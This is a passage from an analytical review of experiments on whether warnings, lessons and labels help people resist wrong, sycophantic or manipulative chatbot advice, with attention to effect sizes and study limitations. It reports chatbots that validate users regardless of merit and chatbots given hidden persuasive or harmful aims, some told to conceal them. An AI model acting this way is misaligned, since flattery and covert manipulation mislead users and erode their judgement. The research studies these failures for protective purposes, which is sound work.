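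The 36 students in the analysis then solved eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and the students had to decide whether to use it. Four of the eight solutions were wrong.

| What students did | Read about limitations | Read general text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a correct answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The better supported finding is that the lesson made students more likely to reject correct answers, since that increase was statistically significant. The fall in accepted wrong answers was not significant. But with so few students, the lesson could have reduced acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13, so the result does not show that the lesson had no effect on that error.

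Signal detection theory can use the students' rejections to measure separately how well they told wrong answers from correct ones (d′) and how much they resisted rejecting any answer (c). Students who had read the general text rejected 44.1% of wrong answers and 19.1% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.73. Those who had read about limitations rejected 51.3% and 36.8%, which gives a d′ of only 0.37. They were also more suspicious of answers overall, with a c of about 0.15 compared with 0.51 for the other group. The sample is too small to establish that reading about limitations made students worse at telling good answers from bad, but there is no sign that it made them better.

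Taking longer didn't solve this. Students who spent more time on their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones.

Rejecting a wrong answer also didn't usually lead students to the right one. Students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times and then chose from four alternatives. They chose correctly 22 times, or 32%, when guessing would have given 25%. The lessons on medical bias had the same problem.

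Short texts have sometimes worked better, and Puppart and Aru cite two examples. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on an AI system's wrong advice after reading a brief warning that it performs worse on unfamiliar data. In one by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text made people less likely to accept bad advice and less likely to reject good advice. These earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's text also told people when to be careful, which is more useful than a list of things that can go wrong.

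### Two hours of practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question if needed.

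Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to work on six science problems on subjects they hadn't practised. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer, and nobody told the pupils this. The analysis compares 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who hadn't.

| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
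|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who took the workshop rejected more of the poor prompts but hardly more of the good ones. Calculated as for the Estonian students, d′ was about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it. This improvement could be due to chance, because the workshop's effect on poor prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on good ones. But workshop pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct followed prompt quality more closely, and this difference was significant. Their final answers were also modestly better.

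So the workshop seems to have taught some skill as well as suspicion. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If those pupils were less diligent than the others, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. Two days is also a short delay, and the pupils had reason to connect a session with a chatbot to the workshop they had just attended.

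Practice may explain why the workshop did better than the Estonian text. The pupils had to make a prediction, see the chatbot's output and respond to it, much as the Berlin trainees had to deal with faults that the aid had missed. But the workshop also lasted about thirty times as long as the reading, so time alone could explain the difference. The two experiments also measured different things. Pupils in France could do well by noticing that a question was incomplete, whereas the students in Estonia had to find a mistake in a worked solution.

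Pupils' questionnaire answers about their attitudes to AI and their awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. In Estonia, the students who had read the longer text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they rejected more of its correct answers.

### When the wrong advice agrees with the operator

In nearly all of these experiments, something contradicted the machine. A gauge showed a normal reading while the aid announced a fault, or a doctor's own view of a case differed from ChatGPT's. People often overlooked the conflict or resolved it the wrong way, but training could teach them to look for it. A sycophantic error agrees with what the operator already thinks, so the disagreement that normally prompts a check is missing.

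In the invoice example from earlier, suppose the operator is wrong about 100 invoices, and a competent colleague, checking independently, would disagree about 80 of them. An equally competent chatbot that agrees automatically half the time would disagree about only 40. If it agreed automatically 80% of the time, it would disagree about only 16. In that case, even an operator who had learned to investigate every disagreement, and did so perfectly, would miss the other 84 mistakes.

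Accepting a flattering answer often works more like an omission error than a commission error (following bad advice). The operator has a flawed plan, the chatbot raises no objection, and the operator concludes that there is no problem. This is discouraging because explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Experiencing silent failures in training did help people deal with them.

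That kind of experience is harder to arrange with a flattering chatbot. In the Berlin simulator, a missed fault pushed the readings out of range, and an experimenter went over the trainees' records with them after each 20-minute unit. The students who debugged programs with a sycophantic chatbot also experienced its failures, but nobody pointed them out, and most of the students missed the sycophancy.

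## Warnings and short lessons about AI sycophancy

Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether a warning or a short lesson helps people resist a flattering chatbot. The warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but there is little evidence that they reduced its influence. This evidence is weaker than some of the papers' titles suggest, and the experiment with the most detailed results does not rule out a small benefit.

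### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, described four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and recruited people online who had been through a similar one. Each person discussed their own dispute with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the same set-up as the flattering chatbot in the *Science* study. The analysis covers 2,610 people.

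Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned about sycophancy: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third repeated that warning and added that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how far they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, try to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table gives each banner's effect size compared with no label. Moral trust is trust that the chatbot is honest and well-meaning, and performance trust is trust that it is competent and reliable.

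| Measure | "AI, not human" | Warning about sycophancy | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | Under 0.08 either way | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
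| Feeling "in the right" (95% interval) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair (95% interval) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome, although Ibrahim and colleagues say recent legislative proposals focus on this kind of label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that an AI label had at most a small effect when a chatbot persuaded people to support a policy, even though 97.8% of the people who saw the label could recall it afterwards.

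The two explicit banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot slightly. The largest drop was in moral trust, where the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot more than about 43% of people who saw no label did. If the warning had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

Neither explicit banner had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence. They worry that warnings could give a false sense of protection, because a regulator or company that measured only trust would conclude that the warnings worked.

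### How much benefit the banners could have had

To reduce the risk of missing a benefit because the experiment was too small, Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect they cared about, and recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting it. They would count a banner as ineffective on a measure only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 or more.

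The explicit banners give four comparisons on the two measures of influence, and only the third banner's effect on willingness to repair passes that test. The other three intervals include benefits of up to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so those results are inconclusive by the researchers' own rule. The abstract's claim that the warnings did "not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence is therefore more accurate than the title's unqualified claim that they didn't reduce it.

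A benefit at the top of those ranges would be worth having. In the live chats of the *Science* study, people who talked to a flattering chatbot felt more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, by about 0.6, and were less willing to repair, by 0.26. A banner that made people feel less in the right by 0.20 would undo a third of the 0.6 difference, and one that raised willingness to repair by 0.17 would undo about two-thirds of the 0.26 difference. But the best estimates are much lower. The estimated reduction in how right people felt is 0.09, only about a seventh of the 0.6 difference.

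Both explicit banners contain the same sentence about sycophancy, so it makes sense to combine their results, although the paper does not. Assuming equal group sizes, the two banners together reduced people's sense of being right by about 0.09, with an interval from a reduction of 0.18 to an increase of 0.01, and raised willingness to repair by about 0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.12. An explicit banner may well make people slightly less sure of themselves, but it probably does very little to make them apologise.

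The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than it looks. The explicit banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and the sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09, which wasn't. With about 650 people in each group, these results are practically the same. The contrast is more convincing for the third banner, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 and left willingness to repair almost unchanged.

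A bigger problem is that every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Without a group that used a balanced chatbot or none, the experiment can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. If a warning worked perfectly, people would disregard everything the chatbot told them and feel as right as they had before the chat, which for someone in a quarrel is often fairly right. They would be less contrite than people who had just heard from a critical chatbot that they were wrong.

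Nobody has measured that starting point for quarrels, but Conlon and Schwardmann measured something similar for economic decisions. Even their more sycophantic chatbot left people with opposite leanings no further apart than people who had decided without AI (p = 0.34). If quarrels work the same way, a flattering chatbot mostly leaves people as convinced as they already were, so a warning could change little, however well they understood it.

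The experiment also had no independent assessment of who was right in each quarrel. Some participants presumably were, and a warning that made them doubt themselves would have made their judgement worse. The analysis would still have counted that warning as a success, just as an evaluation with only flattering examples would count general suspicion as skill. No one saw the banners above a balanced chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have lowered trust in good advice by the same amount.

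### Warnings in political conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) as showing that warning labels do not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. There is little evidence from politics, but it doesn't support the idea that warnings work better when people have less of their self-image at stake than they do in quarrels.

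Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) state their main finding in their title, *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*. The following details come from a machine-written summary and still need checking against the paper. One experiment gave 940 people a written warning, and another showed 650 people a video in which the AI validated both sides of the same conflict. In a pooled analysis of 3,982 people, six interventions lowered perceived objectivity by 0.23 and attitude change by only 0.04.

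If those figures are right, they provide some of the evidence that the banner experiment didn't. Assuming about half the participants were in control groups and results were similar across the studies, the margin of error on the second figure would be roughly 0.06 either way. That would rule out an average benefit of 0.15, but the studies tested different interventions, and one of them could still have worked.

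The pooled analysis may not be independent of the banner experiment, because it could include some of the banner groups. It can't include the banner experiment and the two named experiments in full, because the banner experiment's 2,610 participants would bring the total to 4,200, which is more than the pool contains.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue against the user. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning cut such persuasion roughly in half. Warnings about AI can therefore work, and the difficulty seems to be related to flattery.

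### Teaching people to ask differently

A lesson can also teach people to get less flattering answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried this with 60 people who had an average age of 50 and little experience with chatbots. In each task, participants imagined themselves in a survival situation and ranked items by importance on their own, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. Each person did two tasks before the training and two after.

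All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. A second video then gave 28 of them five general guidelines for writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 learned more about how chatbots agree with users, how to watch for their own bias, and five ways to counter sycophancy in their prompts. These included leaving out their own assumptions, asking the chatbot for a critical evaluation, and asking it for supporting evidence. Because both groups had heard the warning, the experiment compares two prompting lessons and can't show what effect the warning had.

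The researchers scored each ranking by how well its top six items matched an expert ranking. An item in first place counts fully, one in third place half as much, and one in sixth just over a third as much. A second model, GPT-5.2, extracted GPT-4o's recommended ranking from the transcripts so the researchers could score it the same way.

People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. For every 0.1 lower a person's first ranking scored, the AI's recommended ranking scored about 0.05 lower. People's first rankings contained an average of 2.21 items that the experts would have left out, and each additional one was associated with about 0.26 more such items in the AI's advice. Users' final rankings were also worse when the AI repeated more of their mistakes.

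Some of this overlap would occur even if the AI had never seen the user's ranking, because people and language models can make the same mistakes about the same situation. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model may repeat items because they are already in the conversation, even without any tendency to please the user. In both cases, the AI repeats the user's error, and the user sees what looks like a second opinion supporting it.

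Compared with the general lesson, the specific lesson reduced by about three-quarters the odds that the AI would put a user's wrong item in the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). The AI's ordering of the wrong items also became less like the user's. But the group that got the specific lesson had started with closer agreement on this measure, so regression to the mean may explain part of that improvement.

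The lesson did not significantly reduce the share of users' wrong items that the AI repeated. Most of the wrong items stayed in the AI's advice, but in different positions. People who had the specific lesson also did not produce significantly better final rankings, although with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. According to the abstract, the lesson "significantly improved AI advice", but the paper bases this on the reduced copying rather than on a higher score for the advice.

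Teaching users to keep their opinions out of prompts aims to change the model's output rather than the user's resistance to it. Leaving out an opinion gives the model less to agree with, and models are generally more sycophantic towards someone who states a conviction than towards someone who asks a question. The user doesn't have to notice flattery in the reply or decide how much to discount it. The model may also raise an objection it would otherwise have left out, which the user couldn't have learned just by distrusting a flattering reply.

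An operator checking an invoice could use the technique by asking the system whether the invoice is a duplicate or a second instalment, and what evidence there is for each, without revealing which they suspect. But they would have to remember to do this each time. Participants did the survival tasks straight after the video, when remembering was easy, and Koyuturk and colleagues have not yet analysed which strategies people used or which ones helped.

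### Why people might trust a chatbot less and still follow it

A warning that lowers trust in a source should also lower the source's influence. The ideal reasoner in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues automatically gives a chatbot's evidence less weight when flattery seems more likely. Researchers have proposed several reasons why real people might not.

The simplest explanation is that the banners barely changed how people saw the chatbot. A warning that lowers trust by less than a fifth of the usual spread between people is unlikely to have a large effect on what they conclude about a quarrel. The pooled analysis by Ye, Kraut and Rathje is some evidence against this explanation, if the summary is accurate, because perceived objectivity fell by about twice as much and influence still barely changed.

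Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered judgement of the chatbot, while flattery influences them by making them feel understood and cared for. Chan and Sengupta explored the same idea earlier, in experiments with a department store's flattery. In the banner experiment, participants answered six questions about whether the chatbot made them feel things such as understood, validated and accepted, and neither explicit banner changed those answers by more than 0.07. We would expect this result whether or not the feeling is what makes flattery influential. To find out, researchers would have to change how understood people feel while keeping the chatbot's arguments the same.

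One study that examined one-sided facts and validation separately points the other way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short political conversations with chatbots. The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and their beliefs more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. The one-sided choice of facts drove these changes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard models had no effect in these experiments, and that chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree shifted attitudes only some of the time.

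This would explain the gap fairly well. A warning may spoil some of the pleasure of being validated, which lowers the ratings, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. Someone who reads four good arguments for their own side can decide that the source is biased and still have no arguments for the other side. The explanation also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that one-sided arguments predicted a chatbot's influence better than flattering language did. It has less direct support for quarrels, where there are fewer facts to select and the comfort of having someone on one's side probably matters more.

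Another possibility is that people accept the warning in general but believe the chatbot was right to support them. Ibrahim and colleagues compare this to health warnings, which people tend to act on only when they feel personally at risk. The bias blind spot makes this plausible, but the banner experiment didn't measure whether people thought the warning applied to them. The video of the AI validating both sides of a conflict looks like a better test, because it shows viewers that the other person would have got the same support. If that video also failed to reduce the chatbot's influence, either people can explain away even this evidence, or believing they deserved the support isn't the main reason warnings fail.

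People who do apply the warning to themselves may not mind. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy grew sceptical and others accepted it, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support described their experiences in interviews, focus groups or a four-week diary study. They listed one-sided validation and dependence among the risks, but kept using the chatbots because other support was unavailable, too expensive or inadequate. This is a reason to be cautious about the banners' effect on people's stated intention to use the chatbot again, which may not match what they later do.

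Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning might make people rely on a chatbot more by giving them a false sense that they understand how it works. The evidence for this is weak. One of the two papers they cite is the Estonian trial by Puppart and Aru, where reading about ChatGPT's limitations made students reject more of its correct answers but did not significantly change how often they accepted wrong ones. The idea may come from a real problem in phishing training, where some employees felt safer after seeing a lesson, but the explicit banners lowered trust in the chatbot and, if anything, slightly lowered people's sense of being right.

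### Ratings as a measure of protection

How people rate a chatbot seems to be a poor guide to how much it influences them, even when they haven't been warned. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot kept people closer to their original leanings even though they liked it less. Some of the experts who predicted that experiment's results seem to have expected heavy flattery to backfire by making people rethink their views, but it didn't.

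A less flattering chatbot can also influence people's opinions, even if they like it less. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated the version instructed to be objective 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But after talking to the objective version, their agreement with the statement under discussion had shifted about 0.36 points further downwards than after talking to the ordinary model (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). The objective version didn't make people change their opinions significantly more often, so the evidence of influence is mixed.

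In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), exposing a manipulative chatbot's tactics lowered both people's ratings of it and its influence on them. The alerts in *AI Watchdog* (2026) reduced compliance with manipulative chatbots, but people did not report more awareness of manipulation. A course meant to protect operators from flattery therefore needs to measure their decisions, because their trust could fall while their decisions change a lot, a little or not at all.

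None of these tests gave users a long course with feedback. The banners took a few seconds to read, and the prompting lesson consisted of two videos. The tests lacked most of what made the better debiasing programmes work, including repeated practice and showing people their own errors. In the banner experiment, participants didn't learn that the chatbot had instructions to take their side until the debriefing, after answering the last question.

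## Warnings about AI that argues against the user

Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot tries to change people's minds than when it agrees with them. The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did little to reduce a flattering chatbot's influence. But in experiments from three other papers from 2026, warnings or labels reduced the influence of chatbots pushing a particular conclusion by roughly a quarter to three-quarters. Older research on persuasion offers one possible explanation for the difference.

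### Forewarning and inoculation

Forewarning means telling people before a message arrives that it is meant to influence them. Inoculation goes further by having people read a weakened argument against something they believe, together with a refutation, to prepare them for a stronger attack later. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961, by analogy with vaccination. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, explains that inoculation relies on people realising that their view is open to attack and then working out how to answer. Giving them only more reasons for their view protects them less well.

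Komissarov suggests inoculating students against AI flattery by letting them experience a chatbot wrongly validating them, but says nobody has tested this. The idea also needs adapting, because McGuire's method protects a view that people already hold, and a flattering chatbot supports that same view. Making people more attached to it would leave them worse off.

Forewarning has a longer experimental record. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled experiments in which a message argued against what people believed. In the 17 that measured attitudes after the message, people who had been warned changed their minds less than people who had not (effect size 0.38). It made little difference whether the warning revealed the message's position or only the intent to persuade.

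The protection depended on whether people cared about the topic. Six experiments varied this, for example by telling students that a new university policy would start either soon or years later. The effect size was 0.92 when the topic affected people directly and 0.01 when it didn't. The first figure would still be about 0.6 without two experiments that had very large effects.

For a warning to work, people also needed a chance to think. In three experiments, when participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning no longer protected them. Wood and Quinn argue that a warning prompts people to rehearse arguments for their own side, which they do only if they care about the topic and aren't busy. An operator who reads a warning and then turns to other work might benefit little from it.

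A warning can even make people give way before they hear the argument. In 20 experiments that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had already moved towards the opposing position by an average of 0.37. They moved further when they expected to hear from an expert, and the shift largely vanished if the experimenters cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting themselves from feeling gullible later.

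Their main analyses excluded messages that people already agreed with. They found only four studies that warned people about such a message, and the warnings had no significant effect. But those studies measured attitudes before the message arrived, so they can't show whether a warning helps people resist being told they are right.

### Games about fake news

The best-known modern form of inoculation is *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread misinformation and learn six common techniques for doing it. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) asked 196 people to judge 18 fake headlines before and after playing either this game or an unrelated one. Those who played *Bad News* became better at spotting the techniques. However, people who had just learned to doubt every headline would also have done well on the fake ones.

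Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment four times with more true posts included. The game again reduced belief in false posts, but it reduced belief in true ones by the same or almost the same amount. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game with signal detection methods, and concluded that the gains largely reflected general suspicion. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, also found no evidence that the game made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones.

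Supporters of inoculation have replied with the same methods. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon and colleagues, pooled many inoculation experiments and concluded that the training helps people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall. Both sides could be partly right if some lessons build that skill while others mostly make people more suspicious.

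The effects also fade. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* cites evidence that the benefits of the game *Bad News* can last up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a five-day game improved how well people recognised misinformation, but the improvement did not last until the follow-up. A much shorter lesson in the same paper had an effect after seven days, so a longer course doesn't guarantee a longer benefit.

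### A short warning before a political argument

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning on 3,208 Americans before a chatbot tried to change their political views. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. People first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbot argued against it. For those who answered between 40 and 60, the researchers chose the chatbot's side at random.

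People read a four-sentence warning that chatbots can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning didn't mention the chatbot that people were about to use. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this made no significant difference.

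In the pooled estimate, the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Orchinik and Rand also pooled the results in points, and found a reduction of 2.06 (0.73 to 3.40). People who saw no warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points, so this second estimate implies a much smaller share:

2.06 / 8.42 = 24%

The two estimates differ because the researchers averaged the results in different ways. They split the data into 32 comparisons, two for the styles of argument in the housing experiment and 30 for the two warnings on each of the 15 issues. They averaged the percentage reductions to get the headline figure and the reductions in points to get the other. Both methods give more weight to more precise comparisons, but a reduction in points is most precise where the groups are large, while the precision of a percentage also depends on how far the chatbot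 moved people without a warning.

Suppose a warning halves a 4-point shift in a large experiment and a 12-point shift in a small one. The average percentage reduction is 50%. But if the large experiment gets nine-tenths of the weight, the average reduction in points is 2.4, which is only 30% of the 8-point simple average of the original shifts. Something similar probably happened here, because the pooled reduction of 2.06 points is closer to the 1.81 points found in the housing experiment, which had about 500 people in each group, than to the 3.23 and 3.50 points found in the second experiment.

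The headline percentage may also be somewhat too high, because the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of issue and warning. If chance made the unwarned group's shift look large on one issue, the warning would seem to have removed more of it, and that issue would get more weight in the average. But the 24% relies on a very uncertain average shift, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34 points. Part of that shift may be regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. The warning clearly helped, and a reduction of between a quarter and a half seems a fair reading.

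People's general trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). This is mildly reassuring, but everyone in these experiments talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so we don't know whether the warning would also make people resist good information in a balanced conversation.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a similar benefit from a more specific warning. In its experiment, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without any label, people moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale. Those who first saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them, moved 6.3 points. A plain AI label had little effect, probably because at least 98% of people in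 every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

### Labels on manipulative replies

The largest effect comes from an experiment that exposed manipulation during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic chosen from a short list. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

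About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the exact tactic, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

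Before and after the conversation, people rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100. Without labels, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With labels, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The effect size was 0.50, about twice that of the British warning. The labels did not significantly change how confident people were in their answers.

The labels were unusually accurate because they came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, it had to write a plan naming any tactic and hidden aim it was going to use, and the interface showed this to the user. A real manipulative system would not normally provide such a plan. The researchers also tried using a separate language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with human judges was barely better than chance (0.010 to 0.106, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).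 Two of the researchers judged the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect labels could do, but employers cannot yet install such labels.

Flattery was one of the chatbot's 17 tactics, but the researchers report only the overall effect of the labels, not the effect for each tactic. The chatbot also used flattery to lead people towards a conclusion they hadn't started with, whereas a sycophantic chatbot flatters people about what they already think. One participant wrote, "I need objective advice, not flattery", so at least one person noticed the flattery.

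The researchers also did not test whether the protection lasted once the labels were gone. People gave their final ratings straight after the conversation, and nobody went on to talk to a manipulative chatbot without labels. People may have learned from the labels how to recognise manipulation, which would count as training. It is also possible that the labels worked only while they were on the screen, which would make them more like the warnings at the top of phishing emails.

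The experiment had no group with an honest adviser either, and there are signs that some suspicion spread to AI assistants in general. After the researchers told everyone the chatbot's aim, people who had seen the labels agreed less than before that AI assistants have users' best interests at heart. Their average rating fell from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7, while the other group's barely changed.

### Why opposition may be easier to resist

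People whose views are attacked by a chatbot have a reason to resist, and they usually know some arguments for their own side. A warning makes them more willing to use those arguments. People whose chatbot agrees with them have no such reason to resist, and the arguments they know best are the ones the chatbot has just repeated. To resist, they would have to think of arguments against their own view.

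Wood and Quinn's results fit this account, because forewarning worked when people cared about the topic and had time to think of arguments. People also seem to be on guard against opposition already. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants viewed chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. A warning therefore confirms what people already suspect about an opposing chatbot but contradicts their impression of an agreeable one.

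The British experiment provides the most direct evidence. Its chatbot argued for a fixed policy whatever the person thought, so it opposed some people and agreed with others. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had looked for flaws in its messages and silently argued against them. The table shows the published statistical model's predictions for people at three starting points, on a scale from 1 to 7.

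| Support for the policy before the chat | Arguing back, no warning | Arguing back, after seeing the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 100 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 50 out of 100 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 out of 100 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

People argued back much less when they already agreed with the chatbot. The warning made both supporters and opponents argue back more, and its effects on the two groups did not differ significantly. A warning can therefore prompt people to question a chatbot they agree with. But supporters argued back so little without the warning that, even after seeing it, the strongest supporters would argue back less than opponents who had not seen it.

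The results of the study with live labels are harder to explain as people defending their own views. The researchers steered participants towards topics on which they had low confidence, so most had no strong opinion to protect, yet the labels still removed most of the chatbot's influence. Discovering that an adviser is working against them may be enough to motivate people to resist its influence. Participants also had less to work out for themselves, because the labels pointed to a particular phrase and explained what was wrong with it.

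Even so, only 4.6% of the 1,927 messages that people with labels sent challenged the chatbot's intentions, while 40.5% went along with it and 28.4% argued with the content of its advice. The more often people went along, the further they moved towards the chatbot's aim, although this may be because easily persuaded people are more likely to go along. If people mostly resist by arguing about content, flattery is harder to resist because it contains little that they want to dispute.

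### Other explanations for the contrast

The contrast could also arise if people responded to both kinds of warning in the same way, by falling back on their own opinion. Doing so changes little after a flattering chat but undoes the whole shift after an opposing one, so the same response makes the warning look far more effective in the second case.

The contrast is also smaller than the percentages make it look. Attitudes in the British experiment had a spread of about 27 points. If attitudes varied as much in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the 2.06-point reduction they found would be an effect size of about 0.08, almost the same as the estimated effect of the sycophancy banners on how right people felt. Orchinik and Rand's result was statistically significant and the banner result wasn't, partly because Orchinik and Rand measured opinions before and after the chat, which makes small changes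 easier to detect. The British warning and the live labels had clearly larger effects, so this can't explain the whole contrast.

The wording may also matter. Orchinik and Rand's text warned that a chatbot may present only one side of an issue, while the sycophancy banners warned that it may agree with people and validate them. Since one-sided facts seem to change attitudes more than validation does, the banners may have warned people about the less influential part of sycophancy. Researchers could easily test a banner saying that the chatbot may leave out arguments against the user's view.

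The banners' vague wording is a less likely explanation. They said only that the chatbot "may" agree too readily, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning was just as vague and worked about as well as the one that revealed which side the chatbot would take.

Timing might have played a part. The sycophancy banners sat above the chat, where people could ignore them, whereas the British participants had to stay on the page with the chatbot's instructions for at least ten seconds. Learning about the chatbot's hidden aim afterwards seems to help less than learning about it during the conversation. In the study with live labels, people without labels rated the advice 4.91 out of 7 for accuracy. After learning about the hidden aim, they lowered their rating to 3.93, compared with 3.15 at the same point among people who had seen the labels.

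The experiments also used different chatbots and covered different topics. People may want comfort when they talk to a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, but information when they debate housing with it.

Separating these explanations would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to get a warning or not, and to use a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them, with the same subject and questions for everyone. No one seems to have published one. The experiment would also need a neutral chatbot, because being affirmed and being challenged may each have their own effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones for this reason.

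The British data could provide a partial answer sooner. The researchers checked whether the warning affected supporters' and opponents' anger and counterarguing differently, but they don't appear to have checked this for attitude change. Their data are public, so someone else could run that analysis. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who already strongly supported a policy had little room to move further, and the chatbot promoted a fixed position instead of adapting to what each person said.

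## How to design and test a programme for operators

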